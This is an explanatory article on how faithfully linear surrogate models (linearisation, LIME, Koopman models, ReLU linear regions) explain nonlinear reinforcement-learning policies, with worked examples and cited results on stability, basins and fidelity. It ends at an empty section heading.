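# Can linear surrogate models faithfully explain nonlinear learned policies?

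## What a linear surrogate of an agent is, and what it has to preserve

A linear surrogate is a simple model that people fit to a trained agent, or to its behaviour, to work out what the agent does. Most such agents come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. The result is typically a neural network. It may land a simulated spacecraft very well, but nobody can look at its weights and tell from which positions it would crash. A linear model replaces the network with a handful of numbers, each with a plain meaning. Explanation also matters to regulators. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to cover what the system provides to help explain its output. Because the agent is not linear, some of what the surrogate shows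 will be true of the agent and some will be an artefact of the fit.

The state, written x, is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. In LunarLander, a standard test environment with a small simulated craft, the list has eight entries: horizontal and vertical position, two velocities, the tilt angle, the rate at which the tilt changes, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. The policy, written π, is the learned function from what the agent observes to what it does, so a = π(x) is the action in state x. (Some policies output a probability for each action, and some agents observe only part of the state. Both complicate the fitting but not the idea.) The environment then turns state and action into the next state, x⁺ = g(x, a). Put the policy into that equation and the action drops out:

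x⁺ = g(x, π(x)) = F(x)

This F describes the agent and environment together as one closed-loop system, mapping each state to the next. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, 2026) treats trained agents this way, as control systems in which g stays fixed while training changes the policy.

A closed loop left to run often settles into a state or cycle, called an attractor. The attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. For a pendulum with friction, hanging straight down is an attractor. Standing straight up is also a resting state, but it is not an attractor because the slightest push makes the pendulum fall.

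### A running example

The running example has a single number x as its state. The environment is dx/dt = −x + u, where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes and u is the agent's action. With no action, x drifts back to 0. The policy is u = 2x − x³, and putting it into the environment gives the closed loop

dx/dt = x − x³

Time is continuous here, but recording x at regular intervals recovers a map of the form x⁺ = F(x). The rate of change is zero at x = −1, 0 and +1. Between 0 and +1 the state rises, and above +1 it falls, so every positive start ends at +1. By symmetry, every negative start ends at −1. A run that begins at exactly 0 stays there unless it is disturbed, in which case it moves toward +1 or −1, depending on the direction of the disturbance.

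Let +1 be the goal and −1 the unsafe outcome, as for a robot arm that parks either in its rack or across a walkway. The basin of the goal is then all the positive numbers, and the basin of the unsafe outcome is all the negative ones. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, 2021) opens with a frictionless relative of this system, a particle in a double well. It points out that a linear system has either one resting state or infinitely many, never three separate ones. A straight-line model of this loop therefore has to get something wrong, and it matters which part it gets wrong.

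### What people hope to read from a linear model

In a linear model y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + …, the sign of a coefficient gives the direction of an input's influence and its size gives the strength (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted such a model to a LunarLander agent that they had trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The coefficient on vertical velocity was −2.69. In one state, the craft's vertical velocity was −0.17, meaning it was sinking, so this term added 0.46 to the total. The total was 2.02, which rounds to 2, the code for firing the main engine. Sinking faster therefore pushes the model's output towards more thrust, which is sensible for a lander.

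Even this reading needs some care, because raw coefficients depend on the units and usual range of each input. The coefficient on the rate of tilt is larger, at 4.57, but the rate was only 0.013 in that state, so the term contributed about 0.06. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a worse problem. When inputs are correlated, as height and descent speed might be on a standard approach, the coefficients no longer measure how much each input contributes. The fit can shift weight from one to the other with hardly any change in the output.

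Eigenvalues similarly help describe motion. In the system x⁺ = 0.9x, each step multiplies the distance from 0 by 0.9, so the distance shrinks toward 0; with a multiplier of 1.1 it would grow. This multiplier is the eigenvalue. A system with many state variables has a matrix instead of a single multiplier, and the matrix has certain directions along which it only stretches or shrinks the state. The eigenvalue of each direction is its factor per step. Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, in which case the motion oscillates and their absolute value determines whether it grows or decays. If every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1, all disturbances die out. In continuous time, the solution of dx/dt = λx instead decays when the real part of λ is negative and grows when it is positive. Redman again uses LunarLander as an example. Falling, hovering and landing may each have different eigenvalues,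 and a good landing should have eigenvalues just under 1 in absolute value, since the descent is slow and stable.

Linear systems also obey superposition, which means that the response to two disturbances together is the sum of the responses to each one alone. Someone who has tested a linear controller against a gust of wind and against a late engine start can therefore work out what the two do in combination. Nonlinear systems lack this property. In the running example, a start at 0.2 ends at +1 and a start at −0.3 ends at −1. If superposition held, a start at −0.1, the sum of the two starts, would end at 0, the sum of the two end points. It actually ends at −1, the unsafe outcome.

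### Copying the policy or copying the loop

A surrogate can copy the policy, a = π(x), or the closed loop, x⁺ = F(x), and these support different conclusions.

A surrogate that copies the policy takes a state and returns an action. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe such surrogates as explaining the link between individual states and actions rather than long-term behaviour. To find out where the agent ends up, one has to run the surrogate in the environment. Errors then compound, because a slightly wrong action leads to a slightly different state, where the surrogate may be wrong again.

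A copy of the loop predicts states directly, but it doesn't separate the agent from its environment. Someone who had only dx/dt = x − x³ could not tell that the environment alone would settle at 0, or that the policy creates the unsafe stable equilibrium at −1. Copying the loop is the natural choice for predicting outcomes, but it isn't enough for finding what to repair in the agent.

The methods fall into four families. Linearisation approximates the policy or the loop by its tangent at one chosen state. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) gives LIME as its example of a local surrogate. LIME samples inputs around one state and fits a linear model to the policy's outputs. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) fits a matrix that maps each recorded state to the next. Koopman models first replace the state with a longer list of observables, which are functions of the state such as x, x² and x³,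 and then fit a matrix to that list. The aim is for motion that is nonlinear in x to become linear in the observables.

Apart from linearisation, which needs only a slope, these methods usually choose their coefficients by least squares, minimising the sum of the squared gaps between surrogate and original. Every recorded state counts in that sum, so a region that the agent visits a thousand times outweighs one that it visits twice. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues counter this by clustering the visited states and drawing new samples evenly around the cluster centres.

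One linear model may not be enough to cover all states. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, argue that a single simple model can mimic the original policy on average but still struggle in more dynamic situations. Their method divides the state space into regions and fits a separate linear policy in each. On a small navigation task and a classic control task, the combined policies matched or slightly outperformed the original network. However, the reader then has many sets of coefficients to interpret, each valid only in its own region. Very local explanations are even more limited in this way. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, observe that scores for individual states do not enable users to reproduce or predict what the agent will do.

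### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the original on a stated set of states. Where actions are discrete, Qian and colleagues count the share of states in which both choose the same action. Where actions are continuous, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues take the mean squared error. A third measure is R², which Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, writes for a network f and its linear surrogate g as

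R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

The top of the fraction is the average squared gap, and the bottom is the variance of the network's outputs. A value of 1 means a perfect match. At 0 the surrogate does no better than a constant equal to the network's average output, and below 0 it does worse.

A surrogate is faithful if what people conclude from it is true of the original policy. Suppose a delivery robot meets a pedestrian in one state out of a hundred, brakes every time, and otherwise drives on. A surrogate that always drives on has a fidelity of 99%, but anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the robot does not brake for pedestrians. Conversely, a surrogate that brakes twice as hard as the robot has poor fidelity in the states with pedestrians, but people would still correctly conclude from it that the robot brakes for them.

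Real agents show the same gap. The LunarLander formula with the sensible coefficient on descent speed crashes the craft when used to fly it, with a return (total reward) of −258.1% of the original agent's. Linearity is only part of the cause. The formula also treats the engine codes 0 to 3 as quantities, as if the main engine (2) were halfway between the left engine (1) and the right one (3), which Qian and colleagues call ill-posed. Logistic regression, which computes a separate linear score for each action and picks the most probable one, kept 99.1% of the same agent's return.

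Their results for a second agent, trained with the DQN algorithm, are harder to explain away. A decision tree had higher fidelity than logistic regression, agreeing with the policy in 78.0% of states rather than 73.0%, yet it achieved only 45.6% of the agent's return while logistic regression achieved 198.4%. Judging the agent's competence from either surrogate would have been a mistake. This was one of the weaker agents, however, which makes percentages of its return swing more widely. Qian and colleagues now treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary check.

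A linear surrogate can match a model closely and still miss something important. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of an ordinary linear regression on the data. The surrogate left out most of what made the network more accurate than linear regression. This result concerns prediction accuracy, not safety, but a policy's response to danger could also be in the small share of variance that a surrogate fails to explain.

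The literature does not use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" consistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) uses both for how well an explanation captures the model's behaviour, while *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reserves "faithful" for surrogates that equal the original on every input in the domain. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, since an approximation loses information by definition, so they want faithfulness graded by task and by region of the input space. This suits linear surrogates well, because a surrogate may be faithful about stability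 near the goal but wrong about where the agent ends up when it starts far away.

Researchers therefore have to state the conclusion they want to draw before they can choose a measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes explanations in general as surrogates for answering a chosen set of queries, and says that researchers have to state the queries, the class of surrogates allowed, and how to score the answers. One failure it lists is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. For agents, the typical mismatch is measuring error over one step and then making a claim about the end of the run.

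### The features that matter for safety

For a safety claim, the conclusions at stake are mostly of five kinds.

- Which outcome the agent reaches, and from which starts. In the running example the sign of x decides this, so a surrogate has to place the boundary between the basins correctly. A tiny average error is no help if the boundary is missing.

- Whether the agent is stable, and by what margin. Stability means that the loop returns after a small push. The margin is how much could change before it stopped returning. Eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.99 both indicate stability, but an error of 0.02 in the second is enough to reverse the verdict.

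- The worst state the agent can reach. A lander may finish upright on the pad after tilting dangerously on the way down, and a model of the end point alone would miss it. Disturbances belong here as well: at x = 0.2 the running example is heading for the goal, and a single push of −0.3 sends it to the unsafe outcome instead.

- What the agent's actions influence. An action and an event can go together in the logs merely because the same state leads to both. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) deals with this by adding random perturbations to the actions and observing how the total reward changes. A surrogate of the whole loop, with no separate place for the action, cannot answer this kind of question at all.

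- What the agent does in rare states. If every recorded run of the running example starts above 0, the data contain no negative state, and a surrogate can fit them closely without any information about half of the state space.

Direct evidence on the last point comes from models other than agents. Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income range. R² was about 0.65 in that range and in the top tenth, but 0.289 in the bottom tenth. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match brackets and then simplified the models' internal representations. With only four dimensions left in one layer's attention mechanism, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns.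 On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version deviated considerably. A different simplification slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A simplified model can therefore make the original look either worse or better than it is in unfamiliar states, so its performance there is not a cautious estimate of the original's.

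## Linearising the policy around one state

Linearisation replaces the policy with its tangent at one state, x₀. The slopes of the tangent form the Jacobian, J(x₀), a matrix with a row for each component of the action and a column for each state variable. Each entry is the rate at which that component changes when that variable changes and the others stay fixed. The software used to train a neural network can usually compute these derivatives directly. Someone who can only query the policy can nudge each variable slightly up and down and divide the change in the action by the change in the variable. The surrogate, or first-order model, is then

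π(x) ≈ π(x₀) + J(x₀)(x − x₀)

In the running example, the policy u = 2x − x³ has slope 2 − 3x², which is 2 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1. The tangent at 0 is u ≈ 2x, and the tangent at 1 is u ≈ 1 − (x − 1) = 2 − x. At x = −1 the policy's action is −1, but the tangent at 0 gives −2 and the tangent at 1 gives 3.

The gap between the policy and its tangent is the Taylor remainder. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance everywhere between x₀ and x, then

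|remainder| ≤ ½ M |x − x₀|²

so halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter. Around x = 1 in the running example, the remainder is exactly −(x − 1)²(x + 2). At x = 1.1 the surrogate gives 0.9 and the policy 0.869, which is close. At x = 0.5 the surrogate gives 1.5 and the policy 0.875.

The difficulty is M, which depends on how the policy curves all the way from x₀ to x. The Jacobian at x₀ contains no information about this, so turning the remainder into a certificate requires a separate bound on the network's curvature.

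### From the policy to the closed loop

The policy's slopes do not decide stability by themselves, because the environment moves the state too. For a loop dx/dt = g(x, π(x)), the chain rule combines the two:

A = ∂g/∂x + (∂g/∂a) J

In the running example, the environment contributes −1 to the closed-loop slope, and each unit of action adds 1 to the rate of change. The policy slope is 2 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1, so the closed-loop slope is −1 + 2 = 1 at x = 0 and −1 − 1 = −2 at x = 1. A small disturbance therefore grows near x = 0 and dies out near x = 1. If the policy slope at x = 0 were 0.5, the agent would still push the state away from 0, but the loop would be stable because the environment's pull towards 0 would be stronger.

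A closed-loop slope indicates stability only at a resting point. At x = 0.5 the state is rising at a rate of 0.375 and the closed-loop slope is 0.25, so the first-order model is dx/dt ≈ 0.375 + 0.25(x − 0.5). The positive slope would mean instability at a resting point, but here the state is moving towards +1, where it will settle. The model also has a resting point at x = −1 and is unstable there, while the real loop is stable at −1, which is the unsafe outcome. Reading off the eigenvalues of a linearisation at an arbitrary moment of a run can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about stability.

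### What the slopes settle at a resting point

At a resting point, Lyapunov's indirect method connects the linear model to the real loop. LibreTexts' *Lypanunov's Indirect Method* gives the conditions for continuous time. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, all sufficiently close starts return to the resting point. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the resting point is unstable. If some eigenvalues have a real part of exactly zero and none is positive, the linear model does not settle the question. (For a loop that moves in steps, the boundary is an absolute value of 1.)

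The method works because the remainder shrinks with the square of the distance from the resting point, while the linear term shrinks only in proportion to that distance, so the linear term dominates close enough to the point. On the boundary between stability and instability, the linear term may be zero. In the running example's environment, the policy u = x − x³ gives dx/dt = −x³, so the state returns to 0, whereas u = x + x³ gives dx/dt = x³, so the state moves away from 0. Both policies have slope 1 at 0, so their linear surrogates there are identical.

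The Hartman–Grobman theorem also states that, near a suitable resting point, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns the real trajectories into those of the linear model. UC Santa Cruz's *Stability analysis of equilibria in nonlinear systems* gives the condition, which is again that no eigenvalue has a real part of zero. Linearisation therefore preserves the number of attracting and repelling directions. Because the change of coordinates may stretch distances, the theorem does not cover speed, and a loop that recovers in a second is equivalent under it to one that takes an hour.

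With trained agents, the goal may not even be a resting point. Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, trained 48 policies to steer a rigid body to a target orientation, or to a target position and orientation. Training did not force the action at the goal to be exactly zero, so they subtracted the leftover action, estimated the Jacobian of the corrected closed loop, and kept a policy only if the largest absolute eigenvalue was at most 0.99. Thirty-nine policies passed. The nine that failed included all six that two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, had produced for position and orientation in three dimensions. Before the correction, those six had settled near the goal without reaching it, so a policy can look nearly successful in simulation and still fail this test. The results apply to the corrected policies,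 which differ slightly from the trained ones.

A theorem in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (2026) proves that an estimated Jacobian correctly indicates whether the true one is stable if its error is smaller than the smallest change that would put one of the estimate's eigenvalues on the stability boundary. With several state variables, this change can be much smaller than the distance from the largest eigenvalue to 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 100) and (0, 0.9) is stable, with 0.9 as its only eigenvalue, but changing the 0 to 0.0001 raises one eigenvalue to 1.

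### The basin and the way there

In the running example, the surrogate at +1 is dx/dt = −2(x − 1). It sends every starting state to +1, including the negative ones, which end at −1 under the original policy. The policy u = 2 − x gives exactly dx/dt = −2(x − 1), so under that policy the basin of +1 is the whole line. The two policies have the same action and the same slope at +1, so nothing computed from those two numbers can distinguish their basins.

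The same problem arises with rotating bodies. Tariq and colleagues prove that if the goal orientation is stable in this sense, the loop must have a second resting point at some other orientation. Such a policy therefore cannot reach the goal from every starting state, although its linear model at the goal has a single resting point that attracts every starting state.

The linear model can still help to estimate a basin if people check the result against the real loop. From A they compute a quadratic measure of distance to the goal that shrinks along every trajectory of the linear model. They then look for the largest threshold such that, wherever the measure is below it, the measure also shrinks in the real loop. In the running example the measure is (x − 1)², which shrinks whenever x is positive and not already 1. The method therefore estimates the basin as the interval from 0 to 2, the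 largest one centred on 1 that contains only positive numbers. Every start in this interval does reach +1, but the estimate leaves out the starts above 2, which also reach it.

For 31 of the 39 policies that passed, the linearisation-based region filled the whole range of starts that Tariq and colleagues examined. For five others, a region based on a measure computed by a trained neural network covered 6.4 to 24.3 percentage points more of the starts. For one orientation policy, the linearisation-based region covered less than 0.01% of the starts, while the network's region again filled the range. They also picked out 55 hard cases, in which the actuators scaled or rotated the agent's commands and quadratic measures did badly. In these cases, the linearisation-based region had a median size of 58.5% of a reference region that they estimated by simulation, even though every start they sampled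 in the range reached the goal. This method tends to understate the basin, whereas running the linear model as if it were the agent overstates it. Understating is the better error for a safety claim, but for most of these tasks the check against the real loop relied on samples and searches rather than proof.

A linear model can also fail to show the worst state a trajectory reaches. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) linearised the environment instead of the policy, and trained a controller on the linear model to balance a pendulum on a cart. The controller also balanced the pendulum in a fuller physics model, and the trajectories looked much the same, but the cart moved slightly further in the fuller model and crossed its 0.2 m safety limit.

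### Linear regions in ReLU policies

Many policies are ReLU networks, and for these the remainder can be exactly zero over a whole neighbourhood. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. The input space therefore splits into regions, and in each region r the policy is

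π(x) = W_r x + b_r

*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) identifies each region by which neurons are active. Setting the weights out of inactive neurons to zero and multiplying the layers' weight matrices gives W_r, which is also the Jacobian everywhere inside the region.

A ReLU version of the running example is

u = 2x − 3 max(0, x − 2/3) + 3 max(0, −x − 2/3)

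This policy is u = 2x between −2/3 and 2/3, u = 2 − x above 2/3, and u = −2 − x below −2/3. These lines are the tangents of the original policy at 0, +1 and −1, so the loop has the same resting points and the same slopes there. Linearising at +1 now gives a surrogate with no error above 2/3. At −1 the surrogate is as wrong as before, giving 3 where the policy gives −1. The slope is undefined at 2/3, and Lyapunov's method would not apply to a resting point on such a kink.

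The usefulness of an exact surrogate therefore depends on how soon the agent leaves the region. Cohan and colleagues trained networks of 32 to 192 neurons on four simulated locomotion tasks and counted the region boundaries between successive states. Along a fixed run of the final policy, the count rose by about 50% during training. The density of boundaries was roughly proportional to the number of neurons and depended little on the number of layers, so doubling the neurons roughly halves the distance over which a surrogate stays exact. The density was similar along runs of random actions, which suggests that training does not create finer regions specifically where the agent spends its time.

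A complete list of regions would describe the policy exactly. According to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), listing them all is feasible for networks with thousands of neurons, while most modern networks have about ten times more. Many control policies are small enough, but the list may be far too long to read. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) describes how to translate small ReLU policies into if-then-else programs with a linear formula in each branch. The underlying decision tree is exponentially larger than the network, and the paper's example pendulum policy has a single hidden neuron. The researchers did not test whether people found the programs easier to understand.

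Even a task that looks simple can require a policy with several linear regions. In *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026), a policy equivalent to a network with one hidden ReLU layer swings a pendulum up from near its hanging position and then balances it upright, using different linear formulas in different regions. Linearising this policy at the upright position would explain the balancing but not the swing-up.

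### Exact linear equivalents of language models

Large language models mostly use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so they have no linear regions of this kind. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, still reproduces a model's output for one input with a linear system. Each nonlinear step multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input, and the method freezes that factor at its value for the chosen input. For example, Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x), which is 0.881 at x = 2, so the output is 1.762. Freezing the factor at 0.881 makes the step linear and leaves the output at x = 2 unchanged.

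Golden froze these factors throughout the network, including in its attention and normalisation steps. This gives one matrix for each token, or piece of text, in the input. Multiplying each matrix by the numbers that represent its token and adding the results gives the model's output. In the revised paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the relative error is below 10⁻¹³ for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

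These matrices are not tangents, so the surrogate matches the policy's output at this state but misstates how the output responds to small input changes, which is usually what people want to read from a coefficient. For example, the slope of Swish at 2 is 1.091, so raising the input to 2.1 raises the output by about 0.109, whereas the frozen factor would give 0.088.

An exact match at one input is also easy to get, because for any nonzero input vector, some matrix maps it to any chosen output. With more than one input dimension, infinitely many do. The match alone is therefore no evidence that the matrix will work on other inputs. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they come from the network's own components. For the input "The bridge out of Marin is the", their strongest directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway". In a few pilot runs, Golden used a matrix computed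 from "The Golden Gate" to steer unrelated sentences towards that bridge.

Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear, not piecewise linear, and writes that a short distance away the matrices will be "extremely different". Golden thinks this matters less for language models, because real inputs consist of tokens and so occupy only separate points. This defence is reasonable for explaining a single prediction. But a safety claim usually covers many prompts, and each prompt is a separate point with its own matrices. Even within one answer, every new token changes the input and therefore the matrices.

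Golowich, Liu and Shetty looked for linear structure across prompts instead. They arranged a model's scores for many prompts and responses in a matrix and found that a few patterns account for most of it. They could then generate a response to one prompt by linearly combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts. This result provides evidence about new inputs, which an exact match at one input cannot provide.

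### Discrete actions

The policy of an agent that chooses between separate actions, such as the four engine commands in LunarLander, has no useful slope. A small change in the state usually leaves the command unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Where the command switches, the action jumps and the derivative does not exist. Suppose the agent in the running example could choose only u = +1 when x is at least 0 and u = −1 otherwise. The loop would again settle at +1 or −1, with a closed-loop slope of −1 at both. This slope gives the correct stability result, but it comes entirely from the environment and contains no information about how the agent chooses. Continuous actions have the same problem at their limits, since a thruster already at full power does not respond to small changes in the state.

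The remedy is to linearise the logits, the scores that the network computes for each action before it chooses. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a ReLU network for these scores, so a linear surrogate for them is exact within each of the network's linear regions. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them changes neither the choice nor the probabilities. Suppose the main engine's logit is 0.6 above the logit for doing nothing, and this lead shrinks by 4 for each unit increase in vertical velocity. To first order, the agent will switch the engine off once velocity has risen by 0.15.

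Linearising the probabilities instead of the logits can hide such a switch. If one of two actions has a probability of 0.999, the slope of that probability is only about a thousandth of the slope of the action's logit lead over the other. The agent would look insensitive to its state even while that lead was falling quickly.

Two logits are equal at the exact point where the policy switches actions. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024) points out that a policy that picks the highest linear score needs a separate rule for such ties. An agent may spend much of its time near these points. For example, a lander that hovers by turning its engine on and off keeps crossing the switching boundary, where the closed loop has no tangent, so neither Lyapunov's indirect method nor the Hartman–Grobman theorem applies.

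## Fitting a local surrogate by sampling: LIME and its faithfulness problems

Linearising a policy requires a slope, and a policy with discrete actions has no useful one. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) requires only the policy's outputs, so it works on decision trees and on networks whose weights the user cannot see. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016, and most evidence on LIME comes from classifiers of images and tables, not from agents. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the 2016 paper by January 2025.

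To explain the output at an input x₀, LIME goes through four steps.

1. The user chooses features that people can read. For a lander these could be the eight state variables. For an image they are usually patches of similar pixels.
2. The algorithm makes altered copies z₁, …, zₙ of x₀, for example by redrawing some variables or greying out some patches.
3. It queries the model f on each copy and gives the copies closest to x₀ the largest weights.
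4. It fits a linear model to the weighted outputs and reports the coefficients.

The fit minimises

Σᵢ π(zᵢ) (f(zᵢ) − w₀ − w·zᵢ′)² + λ|w|², with π(z) = exp(−D(x₀, z)² / σ²)

Here zᵢ′ describes the copy in the readable features, D is a distance, and σ is the kernel width, or bandwidth. The penalty λ pulls the coefficients towards zero. The user can also keep the model sparse by limiting the number of nonzero coefficients. For a policy with discrete actions, f is the probability or the logit of one action.

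The user therefore has to choose the features, the sampling distribution, the number of samples, the distance function, the kernel width, the penalty and the limit on coefficients. None of these choices is determined by the policy, and different choices can give opposite explanations.

### How the width can reverse the answer

The running example shows this with the simplest version of LIME, which draws Gaussian samples around x₀ with standard deviation s, weights them equally and has no penalty. Write each sample as x₀ + ξ. With many samples, the least-squares slope is the average of ξ·f(x₀ + ξ) divided by s². For the policy u = 2x − x³, the odd powers of ξ average to zero, ξ² averages to s² and ξ⁴ to 3s⁴, which leaves

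fitted slope = 2 − 3(x₀² + s²)

The true slope is 2 − 3x₀², so the samples add an error of −3s². The fitted slope is the average of the true slope over all the samples. This holds for smooth policies in general. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) cites a proof that a continuous version of LIME agrees, in expectation, with SmoothGrad, a method that averages slopes over Gaussian samples.

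At x₀ = 0.7 the true slope is +0.53. The fit gives the following, where R² measures fidelity on the samples themselves:

| Width s | Fitted slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.52 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | +0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | +0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −2.47 | 0.29 |
| 2 | −11.47 | 0.50 |

The agent pushes slightly more as x rises, from 1.057 at x = 0.7 to 1.088 at x = 0.8, but the surrogate with s = 0.5 has a negative slope. This happens because the policy turns downwards at about x = 0.82, and the samples beyond that value outweigh those near the point being explained. The R² of 0.02 shows that the fit is poor. At larger widths, however, R² rises while the slope gets worse, so a surrogate with a moderate R² can still have a slope of the wrong sign.

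The same error can make an unstable resting point look stable. At x₀ = 0, the boundary between the two basins, samples of width 0.6 give a policy slope of 0.92 instead of 2, and so a closed-loop slope of −0.08 instead of +1.

LIME's version for tables has a further complication, because it does not centre its samples on x₀. It draws them from a distribution estimated from the training data and relies on the weights to make the fit local. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what this does when the samples are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the weights are exp(−|x − x₀|²/2ν²). The result is equivalent to equally weighted Gaussian samples with

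centre = (ν²μ + σ²x₀) / (ν² + σ²), variance = ν²σ² / (ν² + σ²)

Suppose the agent's recorded states have mean μ = 1, because it spends most of its time near the goal, and that σ and ν are both 0.5. An explanation of x₀ = 0.7 is then centred at 0.85, and the fitted slope is −0.54. If it were centred at 0.7 with the same variance, the slope would be +0.155, so the shift alone reverses the sign here. The shift is proportional to the distance between x₀ and μ, so explanations of unusual states are pulled furthest towards the agent's behaviour in ordinary ones.

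### What the default settings do to a coefficient

By default, tabular LIME also divides each variable into four bins with equal shares of the data. Each variable's readable feature is 1 if a sample falls into the same bin as x₀ and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient then measures the difference in output between samples inside and outside that bin rather than a slope.

In the running example, let the samples be spread evenly from −2 to 2, with bin edges at −1, 0 and 1. The average action is 0.75 in the bin from 0 to 1 and −0.25 elsewhere, so the coefficient is 1. LIME gives this same explanation at x = 0.1, where the policy's slope is 1.97, and at x = 0.9, where the slope is −0.43. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove that, apart from sampling noise, all inputs that share the same bins get the same explanation. The explanation can change completely when an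 input crosses a bin edge.

This follows from their main theorem, which gives an exact formula for the coefficients when there are many samples. The theorem assumes that the model's output is bounded, that there is no penalty, and that x₀ lies within the range of the data used to set the bins. The first two assumptions are mild, since the default penalty hardly matters at the default width. The third means the theorem does not cover a state more extreme than any on record, which may be the state a safety reviewer most wants to ask about.

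LIME's coefficient for a feature tends to zero if the model ignores that feature, and if the model is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the true one. But the constant of proportionality differs between features and can be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a linear model with ten features on an input near the middle of the data. LIME gave sizeable coefficients with four bins, but with five bins all ten were close to zero, because the average value in the central bin equalled the average over the other bins. On a nonlinear model of wine data, a coefficient changed sign as they varied the width.

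They found similar effects in an earlier analysis of a slightly simplified LIME. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. These failures occur on linear models, which a linear surrogate could in principle copy perfectly.

Tabular LIME also samples each variable independently, even when the variables are strongly correlated in the data. In LunarLander, it could generate a state in which the craft is high above the pad with both legs touching the ground. The policy was never trained on such states, but LIME fits the surrogate to its outputs there just as it does to any others.

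### Why a smaller width is not enough

Shrinking the width until the policy looks linear also fails with LIME's way of sampling. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest that classifies wines, with the bins switched off. The default width of 0.75 and a width of 100 gave different rankings of the features, and at a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. LIME had drawn its samples without regard to the width, so at 0.1 almost all the weight fell on x₀ itself, and a slope can't be estimated from a single point. For the two wines whose fidelity they plotted, the surrogate explained at most 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs at any width.

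In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found the same weakness in LIME for images, where each sample removes about half of the patches. For an image with 20 patches and the default width of 0.25, a sample with half the patches missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. With one patch missing, the weight is still only about 10⁻⁷, and just two samples in 100,000 have one patch missing or none. The weighted error is therefore tiny whatever the coefficients are, so the penalty dominates the fit and pushes them towards zero. Their ranking then depends on which few relevant samples the random draw included.

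Tan and colleagues ran LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten random seeds per image, and compared the 20 most important patches from each run. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches that two lists share by the number that appear in either. With over 2,000 samples, the index was about 0.4, so two runs on the same image and network shared roughly 11 of their top 20 patches. The R² was also close to zero.

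Knab and colleagues sort the known problems into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and note that fixing one can worsen another. Locality concerns whether the samples represent the surroundings of x₀, and stability concerns whether the explanation survives a new random draw or a small change to the input. Both are separate from fidelity. With unlimited samples, LIME would give a slope of −0.22 in every run of the running example, but the slope would still have the wrong sign.

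### Repairs and what they leave open

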